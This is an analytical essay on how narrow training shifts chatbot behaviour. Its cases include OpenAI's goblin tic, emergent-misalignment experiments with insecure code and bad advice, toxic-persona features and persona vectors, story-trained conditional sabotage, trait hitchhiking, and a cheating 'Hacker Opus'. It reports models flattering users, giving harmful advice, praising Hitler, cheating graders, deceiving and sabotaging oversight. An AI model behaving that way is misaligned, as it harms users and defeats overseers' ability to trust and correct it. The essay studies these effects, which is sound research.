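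Both kinds of answer were written for the same task, so a taste for fantasy games among Nerdy users can't explain the difference in scores. The audit also supplied a mechanism, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. But the figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways that may have raised them instead. In that case, training would still make goblins more common, along with the rest of the playfulness.

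OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The Nerdy prompt can't be the whole cause of this result, because half of the comparison didn't use it. Fashion is also a poor explanation for the rise, since the habit grew during reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights but not the text it learned from in pre-training.

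The habit's even growth is compatible with its remaining so concentrated. Suppose that before training, goblins appear in 1 in 10,000 ordinary responses and 80 in 10,000 Nerdy ones, and that training doubles both rates. If Nerdy responses are 2.5 per cent of the total, they contain about two-thirds of the goblins both before and after training. Withdrawing the Nerdy prompt would then remove most of the goblins at once, but ordinary responses would still mention them twice as often as before training.

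OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Some other reward could in principle have raised both rates together. The cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI has not reported doing. Even so, no developer has published as complete a chain of evidence for Bing, GPT-4o or Grok.

### How rewarded answers became training data

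A reward can also have effects after the training run that used it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that begins when a reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to contain the word "goblin". The model then uses the word more often. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

The loop can spread the habit beyond the prompt that produced it. During reinforcement learning, mentioning goblins increased the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the whole sample answer, including any goblins, regardless of why it scored well. If the sample appears with an ordinary prompt, or with none, the model learns to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI has not said which prompts accompanied the reused answers.

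OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. GPT-5.5 launched in April without the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. The loop helps explain this increase, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

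Mother Jones likens the episode to Grok's repeated references to "white genocide" in May 2025, but Grok's off-topic replies ended within hours, as one would expect if xAI had simply withdrawn a bad instruction. Withdrawing ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt ended only the goblin mentions that the prompt had been amplifying.

A laboratory study modelled on the goblins suggests that the order of training matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. Some of the training used a persona in the system prompt, and some used no system prompt. The researchers then counted mentions of goblins under the training persona and under various other prompts.

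| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was trained into the habit only under a persona, the habit stayed almost entirely within that persona. This was about as true of the persona that used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as it was of the average persona. But when the ordinary assistant already had the habit, the same persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences all the others.

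This partly supports OpenAI's account, because it shows that training a model to mention goblins under one prompt can make it mention them more under others, at least when earlier training has already put them in over 40 per cent of its answers. But it also suggests that the Nerdy reward might not have spread the habit so evenly by itself. An earlier goblin habit in the ordinary assistant, or the reuse of Nerdy answers as training data, may have made that even spread possible. The comparison is loose, because these models were far smaller than ChatGPT's and learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

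### Hiding the habit and training it out

When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. It was too late to change the model's training, so the company added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that OpenAI explained the goblins only after people had found the instruction and started talking about it.

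The instruction did not change the model's weights. OpenAI's report includes a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone can carry out a prompt swap on the same weights.

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had in effect already tried GPT-5.5 without the instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's statement that it did not use the instruction, and includes a plot of creature words across OpenAI's models that confirmed the trend. The habit therefore appeared on another service running the same model, as expected if training rewards caused it. It was not strong, however. The same post describes about an hour of simple one-message tests on GPT models at a high reasoning setting, with and without the Codex prompt, that produced no goblins. A persistent trait can still appear only rarely, so a few trials can easily miss it.

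Nobody has published how often Codex mentions goblins with and without the instruction. Zhao and colleagues tested how far a prompt can suppress a more serious trait. After they trained a small model to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none. An instruction can therefore suppress much of a trained disposition and still leave some of it visible.

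To remove the habit itself, OpenAI dropped the training reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These steps address the cause, but they can only help models trained afterwards. The filter also removes only what it is designed to detect. A list containing only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed examples that mention raccoons, and a list of animals would miss other forms the same playfulness might take.

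It is unclear how well this worked. In April, Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but nobody appears to have published a count of goblin mentions for any model after GPT-5.5. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They found few comparable measurements of any company's newest models. In its notes on GPT-6, OpenAI promised less stock terminology and less awkward phrasing, but it gave chosen examples rather than rates. One user complained that Astra's prose was dense, which is a different fault. The absence of new goblin stories is weak evidence that the fix worked, because a leftover instruction could also keep goblins out of the model's answers. A count on a service without such an instruction, such as Arena, would be more informative.

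### A lasting habit that is not a value

It would be strange to say that GPT-5.5 valued goblins, even though the goblin habit does well on tests of persistence. The habit was in the weights, and it continued after the removal of the Nerdy prompt, a move to another company's service and the release of new models.

The working definition of a value requires a disposition to favour some conduct or outcomes, but the goblin habit favoured a word. It better fits Wu and colleagues' definition of a verbal tic, a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. If we delete the goblins from advice about cleaning a dirty oven, the advice stays the same. If we delete the compliments from GPT-4o's flattery, bad advice remains. Wu and colleagues note that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments. Such a list is therefore a better remedy for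 goblins, which involved little judgment, than for flattery.

A model that valued goblins would presumably show it in other ways. It might recommend a fantasy novel to someone who had asked for a history book, or choose a goblin story when free to pick any task. The strongest evidence would be a willingness to give up something else for the sake of goblins. OpenAI reports no behaviour of this kind, though it doesn't report looking for any. The misplaced metaphors did make some answers slightly worse, but verbal tics do the same to people's speech without the speakers wanting anything from them.

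The persistence of a disposition is evidence of where it is stored and how widely it reaches, but little evidence of what it is for. Zhao and colleagues tested the goblin habit in the same way as two more serious behaviours: sycophancy, measured by how often a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and cheating on programming tasks with code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. After both stages of training, the average rates under prompts other than the training persona were 68.0 per cent for goblins, 70.8 per cent for sycophancy and 71.0 per cent for cheating, too close to distinguish the verbal tic from the more serious behaviours.

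Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a trait much closer to a value. Its author thinks current models tend to pursue the appearance of having done a task well, across many kinds of work and possibly at the expense of other objectives. This tendency would affect what a model does when looking successful and being successful require different actions. But the author suspects that most of the behaviour comes from a mix of motivations that happened to work in training, rather than from one coherent aim.

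OpenAI meant to reward playfulness, and the goblins may have been only the easiest part of it to count. If GPT-5.5 had also become more inclined to joke when someone needed a serious answer, that tendency would be a better candidate for a value than any metaphor, because it concerns how to treat people. OpenAI tracked creature words outside the Nerdy personality but published no measure of playfulness there.

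### What critics made of it

Some readers of OpenAI's report thought the company had applied a superficial fix to a training process it poorly understood. "Superficial" fairly describes the line in the Codex prompt, but not the changes in rewards and data. The criticism that OpenAI poorly understood its training is better supported, because the company had measured the rise in November but trained at least one more model on goblin-filled examples before it found the cause.

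*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay written the week after the report, takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues its order to make paperclips at the expense of everything else. People often object that such a disaster would need a very sophisticated agent. The essay answers that a reward in ChatGPT spread beyond its intended conditions through shared weights and reused data alone, with no agent or strategy involved. OpenAI's evidence supports this account of how the reward spread, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow, which the essay acknowledges would also require autonomous goals, planning and the acquisition of resources.

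The essay also notes that OpenAI could find this habit by searching for a noun, whereas no text search would reveal that a reward had changed how often a model uses its tools, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. It infers that such leaks are probably much more common than the episodes people notice. It offers no count, but the inference is plausible, since OpenAI's first check included the word "goblin" only because one researcher had happened to see a few. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing models, but it hasn't said whether they can find a habit that nobody has thought to look for.

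## Laboratory models whose broad conduct changed after narrow training

OpenAI's models came to mention goblins across many subjects, but little besides their word choice changed. In laboratory experiments, equally narrow training has changed how a model treats people, even on subjects the training didn't cover. When the new conduct is harmful, researchers call this emergent misalignment. They know what they trained the model on, and they can ask it the same questions under the same system prompt before and after training. That rules out the prompt as the cause of the change and makes these models a useful standard for judging the public cases.

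### From insecure code to Hitler

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, and then asked it about other subjects. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medications, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were.

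Only the model's weights had changed, but it had become more likely to act like a villain on subjects far from programming. It did not do so consistently, and four in five of its answers were still acceptable.

In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. A model fine-tuned on the answers, which contained the same kind of flawed code, did not become immoral in general, so flawed code alone can't cause the effect. The persona selection model would predict this result. Slipping security flaws into someone's software without mentioning them, as in the original answers, is evidence of a malicious character, but giving a student the insecure code they asked for is helpful.

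Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training in fields other than code could also cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

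Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obviously wrong ones also taught the model to give absurd answers, which the team did not count as misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without giving the model bad examples to imitate. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They infer that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Before the training, o3-mini often mentioned in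 its written reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" instead.

### The toxic persona inside GPT-4o

The team used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pre-training text.

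They then compared how active each of 2.1 million features was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations while it was writing, to see whether it made the model misbehave, and chose the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

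The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that have the model play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. This suggests that pre-training teaches the model a character who would give harmful advice. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples would then make that character more active because it fits them, and the model would take on the rest of the character's conduct too.

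An increase in the toxic persona feature distinguished every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. The team had chosen the feature by studying many of the same models, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks provided a better test. It scored zero on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active than before training, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

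The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment became visible when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature was substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero.

No single feature controls all of a model's bad conduct, however. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, but turning up one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. A model with "bad values" in the everyday sense may have several separate dispositions that usually increase together.

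Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar features in four models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62 per cent by amplifying one feature. They also brought misaligned models almost back to normal by adjusting single features. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the character came from pre-training, though a model pre-trained without such stories would be a stronger test.

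### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, starts with a trait rather than a misbehaving model. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the model's average activation when it shows the trait minus its average activation when it doesn't. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by a similar subtraction.

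Chen and colleagues tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on flawed datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. The further the activations moved, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Adding a vector while the model wrote brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Qureshi, in an overview of work by Owain Evans, who co-authored both this paper and Betley's, compares the vector to a dial. She cautions that it can influence behaviour without explaining a model's full conception of something as complex as "evil".

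Chen and colleagues mainly tried to undo unwanted changes by steering the model's activations, without retraining it. Subtracting the trait's vector after fine-tuning worked but could make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning did less harm, because the activations had already shifted toward the trait, so there was less pressure on the weights to change during training. The method doesn't require anyone to catch the model misbehaving first, so a developer could have applied it to sycophancy before releasing an update like GPT-4o's.

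### What reversal by retraining shows

Wang and colleagues also retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of its misalignment, leaving one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

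The model's quick recovery supports part of the view that its values never changed. On this view, the Assistant's values were in the weights all along, and fine-tuning only made the model more likely to play a villain it already knew, until a little good data made it more likely to play the Assistant again. A model that had really lost its old conduct would presumably need far more than 120 examples to relearn it, particularly when the examples are about code and the conduct is about people.

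But if a disposition that is easy to reverse can't be a value, then the original Assistant had no values either. Six thousand examples, a tiny amount compared with the data used to train GPT-4o, were enough to displace its good behaviour in many answers.

Ease of reversal measures how firmly training has fixed a disposition, while the working definition of a value concerns how widely the disposition holds. A model could have a narrow mannerism that is hard to remove, or a broad willingness to harm people that a morning of retraining would remove. Training that selects a persona can also change a model's values. If the new weights make a malicious character appear often under ordinary prompts, the assistant that people talk to has changed its values to that extent, wherever the character came from. The easy reversal does show that the training had not erased the old character.

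How firmly a model holds its traits also depends on its training. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being into a model's usual reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of sycophancy and deception. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on unrelated tests, which suggests that good dispositions can spread as broadly as bad ones. Harmful fine-tuning then eroded these traits less than in a comparison model.

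Retraining on unrelated good examples can apparently suppress the broad effect of narrow training while leaving part of what that training taught. The model that recovered through training on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered through training on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

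### Traits borrowed from human characters

Training examples don't have to show an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none featuring an AI, in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In a few, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while staying friendly.

The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety, with another model playing the user. When only 100 of the training stories (1.7 per cent) showed sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of the conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A model fine-tuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9 per cent of rude users. The new disposition was in the weights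 and covered many topics, but tests with only polite users would not have revealed it.

In another experiment, the stories hinted at what the helper enjoyed. The helper gave good advice about spreadsheets or comforted someone in distress, but never mentioned a preference. Only the narration suggested one, for example by describing fingers that stopped mid-keystroke when spreadsheets came up. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 stories of each type and then made it choose between tasks.

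| Stories used for fine-tuning | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories never mentioned logic puzzles, so the model had learned something broader than a preference for spreadsheets. It also expressed its preference by making a choice, which no character in the stories had done. This preference is closer to a value than the goblin habit is, because it affects what the model chooses.

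The assistant does not copy every character equally. A third experiment trained a model on helpful characters who began talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters who talked about crows instead. The researchers also swapped the animals to check that one wasn't easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful character's quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 per cent. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the pattern, which showed that the model had learned both quirks and that its persona affected which one appeared more often.

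The researchers call this the affinity effect and used it to learn which people the assistant resembles. They wrote stories in which the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted the quirks of characters from elite universities such as Yale 49.6 per cent of the time, against 21.7 per cent for characters from less prestigious ones. The paper notes that such results may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contain no evidence about any AI. A looser version of the persona selection model can accommodate them if the Assistant is built partly from human characters, so that evidence about similar people also changes the language model's predictions about the Assistant.

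### Why rewards spread traits nobody scored

Stories and bad advice put the trait into the training data. In reinforcement learning, a trait can spread even if the reward never measures it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is a score for how much of a trait an answer shows, T is the model's average score, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The equation holds exactly for any trait that can be judged from the text of a question and answer. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step makes flattering answers 1.2 times as likely on average and the others 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.2, or 24 per cent, and the covariance equals this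 increase of 4 percentage points.

It doesn't matter why flattering answers gained. A reward signal may have measured flattery, or flattering answers may have tended to be better in some other way, in which case flattery grows along with whatever earned the reward. A trait can't grow if it appears in none of the answers.

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. The researchers then gave the models new problems with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

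Agreement increased because it was correlated with correct answers. A model that is bad at arithmetic and guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so it earns more reward by agreeing with someone who is right half the time. The change predicted by the equation closely matched the measured change.

This adds a possible cause to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The thumbs-up signal rewarded users' approval fairly directly, but a signal that scored only accuracy could also have made the model more agreeable if users' statements in training conversations were usually right. That might help explain why GG was already sycophantic, though OpenAI has published nothing that would test this idea. The goblin audit fits the equation better, since OpenAI found that answers containing the word tended to earn higher scores.

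The equation describes how much a trait spread but not how general the resulting disposition will be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

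One such strategy is to work out what the grader wants and supply it. This reward-seeking earns rewards on every type of task, while a trick for passing one type of programming test earns them only on that type, and the model gets less practice at the trick as tasks become more varied. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the same qualitative result: enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. Commercial chatbots learn from very varied tasks, so if the prediction is right, their training should favour broad dispositions more than a narrow laboratory exercise does.

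The spread can still have limits. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Its misconduct carried over to new subjects only when the situation looked like a test.

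Astral Codex Ten suggests, as a guess, that the model may treat cheating on a test as permitted, much as Betley's model treated insecure code for a class. A related idea from nostalgebraist is that reflexes, such as a clickbait style of writing, carry over from training to ordinary use, while planned pursuit of a goal does not. Flattery and the goblins would both be reflexes in this sense.

### GPT-4o and Grok beside the laboratory models

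| Sign in the laboratory | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct changes when the weights change and the prompt doesn't | Very likely, though OpenAI has published no rates | Unknown; the worst posts came and went with the instructions |
| The change reaches unrelated subjects | Yes, from business plans to anger and medication | Within public threads; the private version reportedly behaved normally |
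| The change holds across personas | No published test | No test of Grok 3; Grok 4 adopted an antisemitic character on request |
| Persona features or vectors shift | No published measurement | No published measurement |
| Retraining reverses the change | OpenAI restored older weights instead | xAI withdrew the instructions and released a new model |

The GPT-4o update shares the most important sign with the laboratory models, since the model's conduct changed on many subjects after its weights changed. But on all of those subjects it changed in the same way, by siding with the user. Nobody reported that the updated model expressed a wish to harm people or praised dictators unprompted. It was in service for only about four days, so a rare tendency of that kind could have gone unnoticed.

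Asking HH the 44 questions would reveal such a tendency, but a good score would provide little evidence about flattery. Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment requires malice or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so it excludes calling a soggy cereal cafe a promising business. A sycophancy vector would be more useful. OpenAI was well placed to examine HH's internals, because Wang and colleagues published their study of GPT-4o less than two months after the rollback. Their paper mentions sycophancy as a way training can generalise badly, but they experimented on models they had deliberately corrupted.

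Grok's posts superficially look more like emergent misalignment, since both Grok and Betley's model picked Hitler, but the circumstances were different. Betley's model was answering a neutral question, with nothing hateful in its input. Grok had been asked a loaded question about Jews and instructed to match the tone of the thread. Its normal behaviour in private also counts against a general change, though less strongly than it seems to, because the sabotage in *Story Imprinting* and the cheating of Hacker Opus also appeared only when triggered. A weight change that made Grok hateful only in hostile public threads would have produced the same pattern of behaviour.

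The laboratory results make it more reasonable to suspect that narrow training changed Grok's broader conduct. If xAI trained it on the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk had asked users for, the data would have included falsehoods such as the claim about second-hand smoke. Wang and colleagues produced a broad change by training on subtly wrong health advice, even when it made up only a quarter of a small dataset. Nobody outside xAI has compared the weights from before and after 4 July on neutral questions.

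In the insult experiment, training on a hundred stories was enough to give GPT-4.1 a disposition roughly like that of Sydney, the Bing chatbot. The model was mild until provoked and then harmful on any topic. Sydney's readiness to turn hostile when corrected could therefore have come from a small part of its training text.

### Whether laboratory models resemble products

These results may not apply to commercial chatbots, because companies don't build them this way. Researchers take a finished model and train it briefly on thousands of examples that share one flaw. A company's post-training is longer and more varied, and it includes many good examples that could cancel out the bad ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. They add that they already knew which behaviour to look for, and that it was easy to elicit and grade.

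Their more realistic experiments also produced weaker effects. Cheating on real programming tasks led to more deception but not to broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on text written by people produced misaligned answers only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The high rates come from artificial data, so we should not expect similar rates from an ordinary product update.

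But purity of data can't be the whole explanation, because 1.7 per cent of a set of stories was enough to teach GPT-4.1 conditional sabotage. The best reply to the objection is the beneficial-trait experiment, in which OpenAI mixed small amounts of reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios into the normal training process. The effects still spread well beyond the subjects in the data. The traits were good ones, but the mechanism that Soubki and colleagues describe doesn't depend on whether a trait is good. A modest reward signal in a commercial training run can evidently change broad dispositions, which must be true if OpenAI's account of April 2025 is right.

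Whether narrow training changed the broad conduct of a particular product is a separate question. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares deliberately misaligned models to the mice and flies that biologists study, but notes that the dangerous models AI researchers want to learn about don't exist yet. Past chatbots such as HH and the July version of Grok 3 did exist, so unless OpenAI and xAI have deleted the weights, their staff could ask them the same questions.

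## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Most claims that an update changed a chatbot rest on comparing its answers before and after, which can mislead. One of the first such comparisons to attract wide attention seemed to show a collapse in mathematical ability, but it was mostly the model's way of guessing that had changed.

### How a test can invent a shift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots of both models, so the comparison didn't depend on screenshots. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Given 500 primes, the March GPT-4 labelled 97.6 per cent of them correctly and the June version 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The result seemed to confirm what many enthusiasts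 already believed, that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither usually did the arithmetic. In one March answer, the model listed the divisors it needed to try, then said none worked, without trying any. GPT-4's default guess had flipped, and because the original test included only primes, the change looked like lost ability. GPT-3.5's default guess had flipped the other way, so it seemed to have improved.

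A model that says "prime" 97.6 per cent of the time, whatever the number, scores 50 per cent on an even mix of primes and composites, as does one that says it 2.4 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues added composites to a later version of their study, GPT-4's score fell by less than before, but it still dropped from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. Their choice of composites may explain the remaining gap. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas most composites picked at random are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to spot. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June model being less willing to reason step by step when asked. That is a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have recovered the ability.

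The scoring of the programming task had a similar flaw. The June GPT-4 tended to add explanatory text around its code, and the test checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program, not whether the code was correct.

A test of flattery could fail in the same way as the test of primes if it used only bad business plans. In an invented example, an update cuts the share of bad plans that a chatbot praises from 40 to 5 per cent, and the share of good plans it praises from 90 to 50 per cent. The gap between the two shrinks slightly, from 50 points to 45, so the chatbot praises less but is no better at telling a good plan from a bad one. Testers who used only bad plans could mistake this change for a cure for sycophancy.

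Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered fewer opinion questions in June than in March. Such a drop can look like a change of opinion. If a chatbot gives five left-leaning and five right-leaning answers in March, then in June declines four of the questions that drew right-leaning answers, the left-leaning share of its answers rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although it has not changed its position on anything. Reports of a political shift should therefore list refusals separately. This matters for the *New York Times* comparison of Grok's prompts, in which Grok refused in May 2025 to say which side had been more violent.

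### Whether there are stable values to measure

In a talk at Princeton that October, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that results in tests of language models may come from the wording of the prompt and not from the model itself. This problem is especially serious for values, because a value, as the term is used here, has to hold across prompts. If a model's preferences never hold across prompts, no test can show that an update changed them.

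*Utility Engineering* is the main evidence that models have values to measure. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a score to each outcome, and found that the scores formed a coherent scale in larger models. This seems to conflict with *Randomness, Not Representation*, in which Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences shifted.

Both can be right about the wording of questions. A model might lean towards outcome A over outcome B but also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Suppose it chooses A 90 per cent of the time when A comes first and 50 per cent when B does. Its average over both orders is 70 per cent, and a scale can capture that preference. Someone who always listed B first would find no preference. So a coherent scale may describe a model's average tendency and still be a poor guide to what it will write in one conversation.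 The average matters a good deal for a product that holds millions of conversations in many different wordings.

The failure to carry over between issues is harder to reconcile with talk of values, because we expect values to apply across issues. Whether a disposition carries over seems to depend on how broad it is. The models that Trhlik and colleagues tested mostly kept their broad rankings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 steered its coin toss the same way in 50 variants, and Grok 4.3 accommodated conservative users on gun control as well as abortion. None of this establishes that any model has a complete system of values, but we need to measure only one broad disposition at two points in time to say that GPT-4o became more inclined to side with users.

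Measuring a change is also easier than measuring a value, because the testers can use the same wordings both times. Suppose they put a bad plan to the old and new weights in ten wordings. With the old weights, the approval rate ranges from 12 to 30 per cent depending on the wording, and averages 20. With the new weights, it averages 28. That is within the old range, so a comparison that used a different wording for each set of weights could have shown a large rise or even a fall. But if approval rose by about 8 points under each of the ten wordings, the update almost certainly had a general effect. If it rose by 40 points under two wordings and not at all under the other eight, the average is the same, but training has changed the response to something in those two.

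### Asking the model

A simpler test would be to ask a model what it is like. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel. In a separate request for each pair, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100 describing its typical conduct rather than its ideals. They then compared these profiles with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters.

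Most of the commercial models described themselves as heroic and angelic. GPT-5's profile was close to those of Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing helper in *The Good Place*. Grok 3, the model that had praised Hitler in July 2025, rated itself as more angelic than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The team tested the models through their APIs, presumably without the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts, so the rating may be accurate for the assistant they tested, but nobody could have used it to predict how the bot on X would behave.

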